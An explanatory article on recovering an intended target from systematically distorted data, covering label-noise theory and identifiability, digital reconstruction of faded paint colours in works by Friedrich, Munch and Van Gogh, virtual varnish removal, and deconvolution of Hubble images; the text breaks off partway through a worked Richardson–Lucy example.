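# Learning the intended target from systematically degraded training data

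## Why more data does not remove a consistent distortion

In statistics and machine learning, training data is systematically degraded when the examples differ in some regular way from what a model's designers want it to learn. The examples might be photographs of paintings whose pigments have discoloured, or pictures of wolves labelled "dog". The model normally reproduces the distortion along with everything else. Designers can sometimes recover the undistorted version even when no examples, or almost none, show it cleanly. Their success depends mostly on what they know about the distortion, or about the thing it distorted, and only a little on the number of examples.

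### Targets, records and errors

The *target* is the quantity, label, image or behaviour that the designers want the model to learn. The *degradation process* is the rule, random or fixed, that turns the target into the recorded data. For example, a school might have thousands of essays, each marked out of twenty by a single marker, and want a program that predicts from an essay's text the mark a fair panel would give. The panel's mark is the target, and the marker's habits are the degradation process. The marker's mark is a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that the school uses in place of the target.

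Some of the marker's errors have nothing to do with the essay. The marker is tired on some evenings and cheerful on others, and the marks vary by a few points in either direction. This *random error* averages to zero, so more data of the same kind reduces it. But the marker also gives essays with unusual spelling two points too few every time. More data of the same kind does not remove this *systematic error*, because it goes in the same direction in similar cases.

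A single error can become systematic if people copy it. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) build datasets of material properties from numbers in published papers. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, they point out that later papers repeat the errors of earlier ones. If ten papers repeat the same misprint, the dataset gains ten records of a single measurement.

Degradation can affect the inputs, the labels, or the selection of records. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input (here the essay) with a label (the mark). A scanner that loses the last page damages the input, while the marker's dislike of odd spelling damages the label. Selection can distort the data even when every surviving record is accurate. Suppose that essays of a certain kind deserve 8 or 12 equally often, and the school archives only those with 10 or more. The archived essays of that kind then average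 12, although the true average is 10. If the school instead discarded essays by length, without regard to the mark, the average for essays of any given length would stay correct, though the archive might contain no long essays.

### What a model converges on

Many models learn by minimising squared error: the training procedure adjusts the model until the average squared gap between its predictions and the recorded values is as small as possible. Write f(x) for the target on input x, b(x) for the systematic error, and ε for the random error, which averages zero for every x. The recorded value is

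z = f(x) + b(x) + ε.

If the model predicts p for this input, its average squared error there is

E[(z − p)²] = (f(x) + b(x) − p)² + E[ε²].

The cross term drops out because it contains the average of ε, which is zero. The last term does not depend on the model's prediction. The other term reaches its minimum, zero, at p = f(x) + b(x). So a flexible enough model with enough data converges on the average recorded value for each input, which is the target plus the systematic error.

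In the school example, suppose the fair mark for a certain kind of essay with unusual spelling is 14, but the marker gives 12 on average, with a standard deviation of three points. The average of nine such marks typically differs from 12 by about one point. With 900 marks the typical difference falls to a tenth of a point, and with 90,000 to a hundredth, so more data makes the average more precise but does not bring it closer to 14.

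The result also holds for a wide family of training objectives besides squared error. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) describes these objectives as "lining up" predictions with the average observed label while penalising overconfidence.

A model that cannot represent the distortion will not learn it in full, but the distortion can still affect its predictions. If the school corrects all spelling before training, the program cannot treat the two groups of essays differently. With half the essays in each group and a fair mark of 14 for both, it would predict 13 for everyone, which spreads the penalty across both groups. To correct the spelling for this purpose, someone must also already know that spelling should not count.

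### Why the records cannot separate target from error

Could a cleverer algorithm split the average into its two parts? From such data alone it could not, and the proof takes a few lines. Choose any function h. Replace the target f by f + h, and the systematic error b by b − h. The sum is unchanged:

(f + h) + (b − h) = f + b.

If the random error is unchanged, every recorded value stays the same. Any dataset, whatever its size, therefore has the same probability under both accounts. An algorithm's output depends only on the data it receives (and perhaps on random numbers), so it cannot return f when one account is true and f + h when the other is.

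For the essays, at least three accounts fit the same records:

| | Usual spelling | Unusual spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded mark | 14 | 12 |
| The marker penalises unusual spelling | fair mark 14, error 0 | fair mark 14, error −2 |
| The essays with unusual spelling are worse | fair mark 14, error 0 | fair mark 12, error 0 |
| The marker is harsh to all, harsher to some | fair mark 16, error −2 | fair mark 16, error −4 |

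A target is *identifiable* when unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. The fair mark here is not identifiable. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives the same shift argument for any number of imperfect label sources. Adding h to the target and subtracting it from each source's error leaves all the labels unchanged.

They call this point elementary, then show that the missing information can reverse a practical decision. In their example, each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. One source labels the input 2u + z + v, and the other labels it −2u + z − v. The target is either u/2 + v or its negative, and the sources' labels are the same in both cases. A student model that can represent only u and z trains on a blend of the two sources. The best blend gives the first source a weight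 of 5/8 if the target is u/2 + v, and 3/8 if it is the negative. If the student trains on the first source alone, its squared error is 1 higher than the source's own for the target u/2 + v, and 3 lower for the negative. Even with unlimited unlabelled inputs, any procedure without clean labels must, in at least one of the two cases, be wrong at least half the time about whether training helps.

### Identification and estimation

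Identification concerns whether unlimited data could determine the answer, and estimation concerns how much data that would take. People often respond to a disappointing model by collecting more data, which helps only with estimation problems.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, make this distinction for yes-or-no labels from fallible annotators. Suppose one annotator flags 30 per cent of the essays as off-topic. The annotator may always be right, or only 20 per cent may be off-topic, with the annotator catching all of those and wrongly flagging one in eight of the rest (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30). One observed frequency cannot determine three unknowns (the true share of off-topic essays, the rate of false alarms and the rate of misses). A million more labels would make the 30 per cent estimate more precise but would not show which explanation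 is correct.

Now let the annotator's error rate be known. Each label flips to its opposite with probability σ, whichever label is correct. If p is the true share of off-topic essays and q the recorded share, then

q = σ + (1 − 2σ)p, and so p = (q − σ)/(1 − 2σ).

With σ = 0.2 and a recorded share of 38 per cent, the true share is 0.18/0.6, or 30 per cent. Van Rooyen and Williamson call a degradation process of this sort *reconstructible*, meaning that a mathematical operation exists which undoes its effect on averages. (It does not reveal which individual labels are wrong.) The same operation works inside training. If ℓ(y, a) is the penalty for prediction a when the true label is y, and −y denotes the opposite label, the corrected penalty for a recorded label y is

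[(1 − σ)ℓ(y, a) − σℓ(−y, a)] / (1 − 2σ).

Averaged over the random flips, this penalty equals the one the clean label would have produced, so a model can train on the flipped labels and still approach the clean target.

The correction divides by 1 − 2σ, which approaches zero as the flip rate σ approaches one half, so it magnifies the sample's random error. When the penalty counts misclassifications, the upper bound on a model's excess error grows by a factor of (1 − σ)/(1 − 2σ). The bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so keeping it constant requires multiplying the number of labels by the square of that factor. This means about 1.8 times as many labels when 20 per cent are flipped, nine times at 40 per cent, and 650 times at 49 per cent. Buying more labels can solve these estimation problems. At exactly 50 per cent, however, the labels are random, the correction would require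 dividing by zero, and the target cannot be identified from any amount of data.

Short of that point, reconstructible damage changes only the constants and not the rate of learning, but some penalty is unavoidable. When 40 per cent of labels are flipped, the pair's lower bound on the error of any method is the same as for a clean sample a fifth of the size.

How much the designers need to determine from the data depends on their goal. If they know only that σ is below one half, they can't determine the true share, but they can still learn which label is more common for a given kind of essay. This is because symmetric flips at that rate shrink the difference between the two labels without reversing it.

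### Knowledge that breaks the tie

In the shift argument, extra knowledge rules out some functions h. If it leaves only h = 0, the target is identifiable. Several kinds of knowledge can do this, and they are often used together.

Designers may know the degradation process. A *forward model* explicitly describes how the target produces the degraded record, like the flip rate above. The model must be correct, because any mistake in it becomes a new systematic error. In the earlier example, the recorded share is 38 per cent and the true flip rate is 20 per cent, which gives a true share of 30 per cent. Assuming a flip rate of 10 per cent gives 35 per cent instead, and assuming 30 per cent gives 20 per cent. Overestimating the flip rate produces twice the error here, and van Rooyen and Williamson conclude that underestimating is the safer mistake in this setting.

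*Reference data* are examples that have both the degraded record and a trustworthy measurement of the target. If the school sends 36 essays with unusual spelling to the panel, and the gap between the panel's and the marker's scores has a standard deviation of three points, the average gap will be accurate to about half a point. That is enough to detect a two-point penalty. So few essays suffice because the school is estimating a single number. Li and Cai prove a general version of this result for choosing among label sources, in which the number of clean labels needed depends on how many directions remain unresolved, not on the size of the student model's representation. Reference data can also help when designers know the forward model only in part. They can list the candidate processes, train one model with the correction for each, and keep the model that best predicts the trustworthy measurements.

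But the reference data must include cases where the error occurs. Thirty-six essays with ordinary spelling would reveal nothing about the penalty. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) gives the same warning about datasets that mix real examples with machine-labelled ones. If the real examples do not vary in some way that matters for the task, machine-made labels alone cannot separate signal from systematic error.

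Several measurements of the same example can help if their errors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the true answer is known, one measurement's error gives no information about another's. For the yes-or-no labels, Hanada and Futami show that two annotators suffice if the examples fall into two groups with different true shares, each annotator has the same error rates in both groups, and both say yes more often when yes is correct. That gives six unknowns and six observed frequencies. With three or more informative annotators, the grouping is unnecessary. Adding annotators does not make up for a lack of independence. If two markers learned from the same strict teacher and both dislike odd spelling, they will agree with each other and both be wrong. Disagreement between sources reveals only the errors they don't share, so a majority vote need not remove the bias.

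Training data can reveal more about the target when the degradation varies between examples. A scanner that blanks the left margin of every page removes everything there. If half the pages went through a different scanner that blanks the right margin, the collection as a whole would lack only what both scanners erase. Li and Cai show that when known linear processes act on the same target, the records leave undetermined exactly the components that every process erases. Recovering the contents of a particular page, rather than what pages generally contain, would still require assuming that the pages resemble one another.

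When no record shows which process degraded each example, it may be possible to infer the process from the data. *From Garbage to Gold* (2026) analyses predictions from a very large number of error-prone variables, where one of two error regimes applies to each case. If the regimes produce different statistical patterns across the variables, the active regime becomes certain in the limit of infinitely many variables, and the systematic error no longer matters. If they produce the same pattern, uncertainty about the regime stays at its maximum no matter how many variables are added.

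Finally, designers may know something about the target. A *prior* is what a learner assumes about likely targets before it sees the training data, including what it learned in earlier training. Physical law can supply a very firm prior. Manoj and colleagues audited 112 values that their software had accepted from three benchmark papers and found 30 of them defective. Checks that used no reference values, chiefly rules about which numbers a crystal's symmetry allows, caught 21 of the 30. Such rules miss wrong values that are physically possible.

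Milder assumptions can be enough to recover the true labels. *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) considers a case with three true labels and only two possible records. In the school example, suppose poor essays pass 10 per cent of the time, fair ones 50 per cent and good ones 90 per cent, and the school records only pass or fail. If half the essays of some kind passed, they might all be fair, or they might be an equal mixture of poor and good. The mixture is ruled out if we assume that the text determines the grade and that the right rule is among those the model can learn. The three grades can then be recovered from the two records, even though the distortion is not reconstructible.

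### General theories of corruption

Researchers studied most of these situations separately, under different names, before anyone tried to treat them together. Statisticians and machine-learning theorists usually call degradation "corruption". Van Rooyen and Williamson represent it as a *transition*, a table (or its continuous equivalent) that gives the probability of each recorded value for each true value. This covers flipped labels, missing labels and labels that narrow the answer to a few candidates. A buyer of data can use it to compare a small accurate set with a large sloppy one, by weighing the cost of each label against the damage done to it. Van Rooyen and Williamson deliberately exclude corruption of inputs and label corruption that depends on the input, such as the marker's penalty for unusual spelling.

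Wang and colleagues cover that kind of damage and allow the process to be partly unknown. The learner starts with a set of transitions it considers possible. If the set contains every transition, learning is not guaranteed, because a wrong label combined with a wrong transition can predict the records perfectly well. This is the shift argument applied to classification. Their sufficient condition, *separation*, requires that for each input, any two competing labels lead to detectably different patterns of records under all the transitions still in the set. Identifiability is one of three requirements for learning. The training objective must also favour the true classifier, and the models under consideration must not be too complex for the data, which is a matter of estimation.

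The fullest map so far is the typology of Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2026), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*. It sorts degradation processes by what they alter (inputs, labels or both) and by what the alteration depends on. Some of the established models look like this when applied to the school:

| What happens to the essays | Usual name |
|---|---|
| A clerk enters one pass-or-fail result in twenty the wrong way round | random classification noise |
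| The clerk turns fails into passes more often than the reverse | class-conditional noise |
| Whether a result is wrong depends on the essay's spelling | instance-dependent noise |
| The scanner loses pages and the marks stay correct | attribute noise |
| The archive keeps only essays that passed | selection bias |

The type of damage affects how it can be repaired. Damage to labels is equivalent to changing only the penalty, so the natural remedy is to correct the penalty. Damage to inputs also changes the set of functions the model can in effect compute, because the model no longer works from the original essay, so the older corrections cannot be used unchanged. Selection bias fits the classification poorly because a transition sends every true example to some record, whereas selection changes how common examples are and can remove some entirely. Iacovissi and colleagues show that a transition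 with the same overall result always exists, but it does not describe how the archive selected examples.

Another approach is to ask how much harm uncorrected damage could do. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (Mémoli, Vose and Williamson, 2025) defines a distance between learning problems and uses it to bound how far sampling bias, noise or a shortage of data can move one problem away from another.

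None of these theories specifies how the data was degraded. Iacovissi and colleagues note that different processes can turn the same clean population into the same damaged one, and for most of their analysis they assume the process is known. For example, if half the essays deserve to pass and half are recorded as passing, the clerk may have copied every result correctly or reversed every one.

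## Recovering the original colours of discoloured paintings

Paintings change colour as their pigments react with light, damp air and the surrounding oil, and as their varnish yellows. Van Gogh, for instance, mixed his purples from blue and an unstable red called red lake. The red has since faded or disappeared, so the originally purple walls in *The Bedroom* now look blue, according to the American Coatings Association's *A Fresh Look at Faded Van Gogh Paintings*. A museum might want a program that recovers the original colours from a photograph of such a painting. The original colours are then the target, and the chemical change is the degradation process.

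### What photographs of aged paintings leave open

If a model is trained only on photographs of aged paintings, nothing in its training leads it to produce fresh colours. By the shift argument, this is true whatever kind of model the museum uses. Suppose its designers train an image generator on thousands of recent photographs of Van Gogh's paintings. The bedroom walls are blue in all of them, so the model would make the walls blue too, however many photographs the designers added. The photographs would look the same whether the paint was once purple and lost its red or had always been blue.

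Other evidence can show whether a colour is original or has changed. Van Gogh's letters mention violet, lilac and purple in paintings that now look blue. The frame can also protect a strip of paint that keeps its original colour. In Van Gogh's *Snow-Covered Field with a Harrow*, the protected edges show that the dominant green was once more purple, according to Jan van der Lubbe of Delft University of Technology in a press release carried by Newswise. If the same paint continues from the edge into the exposed area, the two areas together serve as reference data for how its colour changed.

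Protected paint may still have changed, though less than exposed paint. *Methods and Workflows for Colour Change Modelling and Reconstruction* (Arteaga, Barandoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a silk kimono from 1992 whose inner surface had faded less than its front by 2024. Even so, the condition of the inner surface seemed to be somewhere between that of the front in 2006 and in 2019.

### Replacing aged smalt in a painting by Friedrich

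When a painting has no protected area, researchers can create reference data by making new paint and ageing it artificially. *Neural network simulation of original colors in Friedrich's Abbey Among Oak Trees* (De Mecquenem, Eveno and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to smalt, a blue pigment that painters used widely from the 16th to the 18th century.

Smalt is a pigment made of ground, potassium-rich glass coloured blue with cobalt. In oil paint, potassium ions leave the glass and hydrogen ions from the surroundings replace them. This disturbs the electric charge around the cobalt ions, and each ends up with six oxygen neighbours instead of four. In this arrangement, cobalt gives the glass almost no colour, so the grains turn transparent and the brownish oil shows through. Conservators cannot reverse the reaction in the painting, so de Mecquenem and colleagues tried to reverse its effect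 digitally.

The researchers mixed modern smalt with four preparations of linseed and walnut oil and aged the samples in a humid oven at 70 °C for up to 23 days. Including one unaged sample for each preparation, they had 20 samples. They measured X-ray absorption spectra, which show how the atoms around the cobalt are arranged, and reflectance spectra, which give the share of light that the paint reflects at each wavelength and so determine its colour. They then trained a small neural network on 191 pairs of these spectra to predict the reflectance from the X-ray measurement.

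The network does not predict the original colour. It predicts how the aged smalt in a painting would look by itself, which nobody can measure directly because painters mixed smalt with other pigments. The recovery then takes three steps. The researchers measure the X-ray spectrum of a tiny paint sample, and the network converts it into a reflectance spectrum for the aged smalt, A. Next they "unmix" the reflectance of the painted area, R, by finding the weights with which A and the spectra of the other pigments best add up to it. If w is the weight of the smalt and P the combined contribution of the other pigments, then in outline

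R = wA + P.

(The actual unmixing uses a simplified version of Kubelka–Munk theory, a standard account of how paint absorbs and scatters light.) Finally they replace A with the spectrum of fresh smalt, F, and keep everything else:

R′ = wF + P = R + w(F − A).

In the last expression, the correction is the difference between fresh and aged smalt multiplied by the weight of smalt in the mixture, so an error in the weight causes an error in the recovered colour. But the researchers do not need to know how many years in a gallery correspond to a day in the oven, because the X-ray spectrum shows how far the painting's own smalt has decayed.

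#### The test on paint of known colour

The network's error was about three percentage points of reflectance on both held-out and training pairs. This is weak evidence, because 191 pairs from 20 samples must include many near-duplicates. A better test used new samples containing equal weights of smalt and lead white. De Mecquenem and colleagues aged four of them for 10 to 240 hours and left one fresh, so they knew what colour the method should return.

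They measured the result in CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Its units roughly follow human perception. People can just see a difference of one or two units between patches placed side by side. A difference of 5 is visible in a direct comparison, though the colours still look alike, and a difference of 10 is obvious.

| Hours of ageing | Weight of smalt found by unmixing | Blue–yellow value (lower is bluer) | Difference from the fresh sample |
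|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fresh sample, measured) | 0.10 | −13.7 | – |
| 10 (reconstructed) | 0.12 | −17.2 | 5.4 |
| 24 (reconstructed) | 0.13 | −18.0 | 5.2 |
| 48 (reconstructed) | 0.14 | −18.5 | 5.1 |
| 240 (reconstructed) | 0.25 | −24.1 | 10.3 |

The method removed much of the discolouration. Before correction, the most aged sample was at least 31 units from the fresh one, measured as a straight line through the colour space. After correction the straight-line distance was about 13. (The published figure of 10.3 evidently comes from a different formula.)

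The remaining error is systematic, however. All four reconstructions are too blue, increasingly so with ageing, and slightly too red, which gives them a purplish tinge. The weights may explain the excess blue. Every sample followed the same recipe, so the weight of smalt should have stayed the same, but it rose from 0.10 to 0.25, and too large a weight adds too much fresh blue. De Mecquenem and colleagues describe the opposite trend in their text, with the weight of lead white rising as that of smalt falls, but this does not match their own figures.

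#### The result for the painting

Caspar David Friedrich painted *Abbey Among Oak Trees* between 1808 and 1810. De Mecquenem and colleagues mapped its chemical elements and reflectance, sorted the surface into 19 groups of similar areas, and applied the three steps to every group that contained altered smalt. In one group, lead white contributed 74 per cent of the spectrum, yellow ochre 10, the red pigment vermilion 9 and smalt 7. The simulated painting is cooler and bluer than the one in the museum.

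The X-ray spectra show that much of the cobalt in the painting has moved to the colourless arrangement, which means that the smalt was once bluer. The researchers also cite the fact that the bluest areas of the simulation are those with the most smalt, but this is weaker evidence. The method turns smalt blue wherever it occurs, so this agreement would appear even if the amount of blue were wrong.

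It is less certain how much bluer the painting originally was. The predicted spectrum of its smalt resembles that of the most aged test sample, on which the method did worst and added the most excess blue. The error will matter less where smalt contributes only a few per cent of the spectrum.

The artificial samples also differ from Friedrich's paint in ways the test could not reveal, because the test samples had the same differences. The modern smalt lacked impurities such as arsenic, and historical smalt varied between regions and periods. The training data contained no highly degraded smalt, although many old paintings do. The model does not account for the binder (the oil that holds the pigment together), grain size or the order of the paint layers. It also corrects only the smalt, so any change in the vermilion or the oil remains in the simulation.

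### Correcting faded photographs of *The Scream*

The version of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* from about 1910, in the Munch Museum in Oslo, contains vermilion, which darkens in light, and cadmium yellow, which fades in damp air. Some yellow brushstrokes in the sky have turned off-white, as the University of Antwerp's *The chemistry of The Scream (1910?)* describes.

Artificial ageing is harder to use here. The Munch Museum's *Researchers have found out why The Scream is fading* reports that light did not cause the painting's flaking and discolouration, so samples aged only under a lamp could not show how it lost its yellow. Arteaga and colleagues did age samples under a lamp, but mainly to predict future damage. They also found that unmixing misidentified some cadmium yellow as chrome yellow, because the two look too similar in visible and near-infrared light. X-ray maps of cadmium revealed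 this error, which would otherwise cause a colour reconstruction to apply the wrong pigment's ageing.

The same project produced a tool that shows how the painting might look in 300 years. Norwegian SciTech News' *How Edvard Munch's painting The Scream might look in 300 years' time* (2026) reports that the researchers had to convert days in a climate chamber into years in a museum to do this.

To recover the painting's past appearance, Arteaga and colleagues used colour photographs from 1971, 1989, 1993 and 2003. The photographs needed restoring too. The 1971 film had lost much of its cyan dye, which left a strong reddish cast. The team first adjusted the dye densities, using the black parts of the film as a guide. They then looked for unchanged areas of the painting so they could compare each area's colour on the old film with its colour in a 2017 scan.

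In *The Scream (ca. 1910) through the Years*, Ciortan, Trumpy and colleagues explain how they chose these areas. Earlier studies had identified the vulnerable colours, partly by shining intense light on tiny spots and measuring the change. X-ray maps of mercury and cadmium then showed where Munch had used vermilion and cadmium yellow. The researchers excluded those areas, along with a corner damaged by water after the painting was stolen in 2004, and assumed that the rest had not changed.

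From the remaining areas, a small neural network learned to convert film colours into the painting's colours, and the researchers applied the conversion to the whole photograph. Write c for the colour of some paint in 1971 and G(c) for its colour on the faded film. The network learns a correction T such that

T(G(c)) = c

wherever c is also the colour in 2017. But if supposedly stable paint has changed from c to c + d, the network learns to return c + d. The corrected photograph then matches the present painting, so the change disappears from the record. Other paints with a similar colour on the film may acquire the same error. This is the shift argument again, with d as the part that the data cannot assign.

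#### How independent is the check?

Arteaga and colleagues had no measurements of the painting's 1971 colours, so they checked whether the corrected photographs showed the expected changes. In the photographs, the vermilion strokes did darken and the cadmium yellow did fade between 1971 and 2003.

This check is only partly independent, because the researchers had used the same expectations to decide which areas to exclude. The fitting procedure makes the old photograph match the present painting everywhere else, so any large difference is likely to appear in the excluded areas. But the procedure does not determine the direction of the difference, and a bad correction could have made the vermilion seem to lighten. The fact that both pigments changed in the expected direction is therefore some evidence for the correction, although random guessing would get both directions right one time in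 four. The check also provides little evidence about the size of the changes, and none about whether the areas assumed to be stable really were.

A black-and-white photograph from 1938 casts doubt on that last assumption. In *What can a historic black and white photograph tell us*, Siozos, Sandu and colleagues (2025) compared it with a simulation of how the same type of film would record the painting now. The dark blue areas appeared to have become brighter. They are mainly ultramarine, which Arteaga and colleagues did not exclude. According to Norwegian SciTech News, Irina-Mihaela Ciortan, who worked on the colour photographs, now says that the ultramarine has faded in some places and darkened in others, depending on the binder.

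The corrected photographs may still be accurate. If the blue changed mostly before 1971, it could still serve as a reference for the later films. Siozos and colleagues also relied on an area they took to be stable. They matched the brightness of the two images on a patch of green, whose chromium pigments are very durable, but they acknowledge that the binder there may have yellowed. An error in that match could make the blue seem to have changed when it had not.

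In a related test, Ciortan and Trumpy, in *FILM2PAINT*, corrected a 1995 photograph of Paul Klee's *Junger Proletarier* using the standard colour patches that the photographer had included in the picture. Their network reproduced the patches with an average colour difference of only 0.8. For the painting itself, the correction reduced the colour difference between the photograph and a 2005 digital scan from 14.1 to 11.2. They suggest that conservators may have treated the painting between the two dates. If so, part of the remaining difference is a real change in the painting, but the two images cannot show how much, so 11.2 is only a rough guide to the correction's error. Measuring that error would require a painting whose colours were measured when it was photographed.

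### Removing varnish virtually

Colour recovery is easier to test on varnished paintings, because conservators can remove the varnish and look at the paint underneath. Monteiro, Cardeira and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving the colors of paintings by removing the protective coating*, photographed five paintings before and after cleaning. For each painting, they trained a small network on a strip about two centimetres wide around the edge, which the frame normally hides. The network learned to convert the spectrum of each varnished point into the spectrum of the same point after cleaning. They then applied the network to the whole varnished painting and compared the result with the real cleaned surface.

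Their colour scale differs from CIELAB, but they likewise treat a difference of about one unit as just noticeable.

| Treatment of the varnished image | Average difference from the cleaned painting |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 |
| Network trained on the painting's own edge | 2.6 |
| Network trained on a different painting | about 4 |
| One average colour filter, calculated from the edge | 3.9 |
| Kubelka–Munk model of the varnish | 8.6 |

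The network trained on the painting's own edge halved the difference and improved all five paintings. The physical model did worse than no correction on four of the five. It assumed a clear, even layer of varnish, while the real coatings were cracked, patchy and mixed with dirt. No single formula described these surfaces, unlike a telescope's blur, which astronomers can measure and invert. The network didn't need a formula because it learned the combined effect of varnish and dirt from examples. Its advantage shrank when the examples came from another painting with a different coating.

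Maali Amiri and Messinger (2021), in *Virtual cleaning of works of art using deep convolutional neural networks*, tried to avoid physically cleaning any part of the painting, even a strip under the frame. They artificially yellowed about 500 ordinary photographs of people, towns and countryside, together with some colour charts. Their three filters reduced the blue channel to 70, 50 or 30 per cent of its original strength. They trained a network to turn the yellowed pictures back into the originals, then applied it to two paintings by Leonardo da Vinci, the *Mona Lisa* and *The Virgin and Child with Saint Anne*.

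The network relies on a prior about how skies, faces and buildings usually look, and on a forward model of yellowing, which the researchers supplied when they chose the filter. The choice of filter matters a great deal, since a network trained on pictures with half their blue learns roughly to double it. Maali Amiri and Messinger chose the filter's strength for each painting by comparing the uncleaned image with a cleaned version, which a conservator who wanted to preview a cleaning would not have.

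Another weakness of their evaluation is that the "cleaned" *Mona Lisa* was itself a simulation, which other researchers had calculated from samples of period pigments with and without varnish. A close match would show only that two simulations agree. The method also keeps the lightness of the uncleaned image to preserve sharp detail, so it cannot correct the darkening that old varnish causes. Lightness accounted for most of the change in the five paintings that Monteiro and colleagues cleaned. The average difference falls from 5.3 to 1.7 when lightness is left out.

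Simulated damage can also produce misleading test scores. *Neural Restoration of Greening Defects in Historical Autochrome Photographs* (2025) deals with early colour photographs on glass plates, in which moisture makes a green dye spread. The researchers had no pictures of the same plate before and after damage, so they added artificial green stains to 306 undamaged photographs. Their first simulation looked unrealistic and they made a better one, but the same type of network scored almost equally well on both, at 34.3 and 34.8 decibels on a standard measure of image accuracy. The score measures how well a network reverses the simulated damage, whether or not that damage is realistic. On real photographs, the final method made the stains less visible but often left bluish tones, and it struggled to reproduce the original colours.

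Cleaned paint gives the most trustworthy reference data of these methods, but those data show how the paint looks today without its varnish rather than how it looked originally. If a purple has turned blue under the varnish, a network trained on a cleaned strip will return the blue.

### Original appearance and the painter's intention

The fresh colours may not be what the painter wanted people to see. Van Gogh knew that his colours would fade, and so chose to use them "too raw", because "time will only soften them too much". This can be read in two ways, and chemical analysis cannot show which is right. He may have made the colours stronger than he wanted so that they would look right later, in which case a perfect reconstruction of the fresh paint would be too harsh. But "too much" suggests that he expected to regret the fading, and the fresh colours may then be closer to his wishes than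 any later state of the painting.

How a painting should look after virtual restoration depends partly on whether the painter wanted varnish. Some did not, and later owners added it to protect the work, as Maali Amiri and Messinger note. For those paintings, virtually removing the varnish brings the image closer to what the painter intended. Other painters relied on fresh varnish to deepen colours and increase contrast, so a faithful simulation would have to add new varnish after removing the old. In one painting that Monteiro and colleagues studied, cleaning reduced the number of distinguishable colours by about a fifth. They suggest that the old coating may still have been enriching the colours, although cracks in it could also have affected the measurement.

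Researchers have to decide which appearance they want to recover before they can measure how close they have come. They might choose the paint on the day it dried, the finished picture under fresh varnish, or the softer colours the painter expected after a few decades. Arteaga and colleagues write that ideas of an object's "true" appearance depend on cultural interpretation as well as material evidence, and there may be no single correct choice.

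## Correcting telescope images when the instrument's flaw is known

Astronomers who restored the Hubble Space Telescope's first images had a clearer target than restorers of paintings have, and a far better description of the damage. They wanted the picture a correctly shaped mirror would have formed. The outer edge of Hubble's main mirror was too flat by 2.2 micrometres, about a fiftieth of the thickness of a human hair, according to NASA. Light from different parts of the mirror therefore focused at different distances. From its launch in 1990 until astronauts fitted corrective optics in December 1993, every star in Hubble's images had a wide halo.

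*Forgotten treasures in the HST/FOC UV imaging polarimetric archives* (2023) reports that the Faint Object Camera, one of Hubble's original instruments, put only 15 to 18 per cent of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds (about the apparent width of a small coin 40 kilometres away). It should have put 70 per cent there. Further pictures would have had the same halo, so astronomers tried to remove it by calculation.

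### How a blur acts on an image

The *point spread function* is the image that an instrument forms of a single point of light. A scene is a collection of points, and each adds its own copy of this pattern, scaled by its brightness. Adding up the copies is called *convolution*, and *deconvolution* is the attempt to undo it. In one dimension, if O is the true scene, P the point spread function and N the random noise, the recorded image is

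I(x) = Σ P(u) O(x − u) + N(x),

where the sum runs over every distance u that light strays. This is a forward model of the telescope.

The effect of a blur is easier to see if we treat the image as a sum of regular light-and-dark waves. The number of waves per unit of distance is their *spatial frequency*. Broad features consist mostly of low frequencies, while fine detail needs high ones. Take a wave cos(kx), and a blur that shifts half the light a distance u to the left and half the same distance to the right. Since

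½ cos(k(x − u)) + ½ cos(k(x + u)) = cos(ku) cos(kx),

the result is the same wave multiplied by a constant. Any symmetric blur is a mixture of such shifts, so it also multiplies each frequency by a single factor, P̃(k). (An asymmetric blur moves the waves sideways as well.) If a tilde marks the frequency content of each image, then

Ĩ(k) = P̃(k) Õ(k) + Ñ(k).

The factor is usually close to 1 for low frequencies and close to 0 for high ones. The obvious way to recover the scene is to divide by it:

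Ĩ/P̃ = Õ + Ñ/P̃.

This returns the true scene exactly, but it also divides the noise by very small numbers. *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) points out that the high-frequency noise then grows enormously.

#### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with true brightnesses a and b. The blur leaves 75 per cent of each pixel's light in place and sends 25 per cent to the other, so the recorded values are

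y₁ = 0.75a + 0.25b and y₂ = 0.25a + 0.75b.

The blur leaves the sum of the two values at a + b but halves their difference to 0.5(a − b). To recover the scene, we keep the recorded sum and double the recorded difference. If the true values are 100 and 20, the detector records 80 and 40. Keeping their sum of 120 and doubling their difference from 40 to 80 gives back 100 and 20.

Doubling the difference also doubles its noise. If random errors change the record to 82 and 38, the calculation returns 104 and 16, so errors of two units become errors of four. Averaging four exposures would halve the noise and offset the doubling.

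With a blur of 51/49, the recorded difference is 2 per cent of the true one. The correction multiplies noise by 50, and compensating would take 2,500 exposures. With a blur of 50/50, both pixels record 60. The true values might be 100 and 20, or 60 and 60, or any other pair that adds to 120. The blur has multiplied the difference by zero, so the difference is no longer identifiable and further exposures cannot help.

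### The Richardson–Lucy method

One way to limit the noise is to apply a weaker correction at frequencies where noise is stronger relative to the signal. The *Wiener filter* does this by multiplying the recorded frequencies by P̃/(P̃² + r), where r is the ratio of noise power to signal power. This is the same as dividing by P̃ when noise is negligible, and it gives a result close to zero when noise dominates. The method requires an estimate of r and tends to produce false ripples along sharp edges.

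Astronomers often used the Richardson–Lucy method on Hubble's images instead. It starts from a guess, usually a uniform image, and repeats four steps:

1. Blur the current guess with the known point spread function.
2. Divide the recorded image by this blurred guess, pixel by pixel. A ratio above 1 means that the guess is too faint there.
3. Spread these ratios back over the pixels that could have contributed the light, using the mirror image of the point spread function.
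4. Multiply the guess by the result.

In symbols, with ∗ for convolution and P′ for the mirrored point spread function,

new O = O × [P′ ∗ (I / (P ∗ O))].

Here are the steps for the two-pixel image with a 75/25 blur and recorded values of 80 and 40:

| Steps completed | Guess | Guess after blurring | Recorded ÷ blurred | Multiply guess by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.17, 0.83 |
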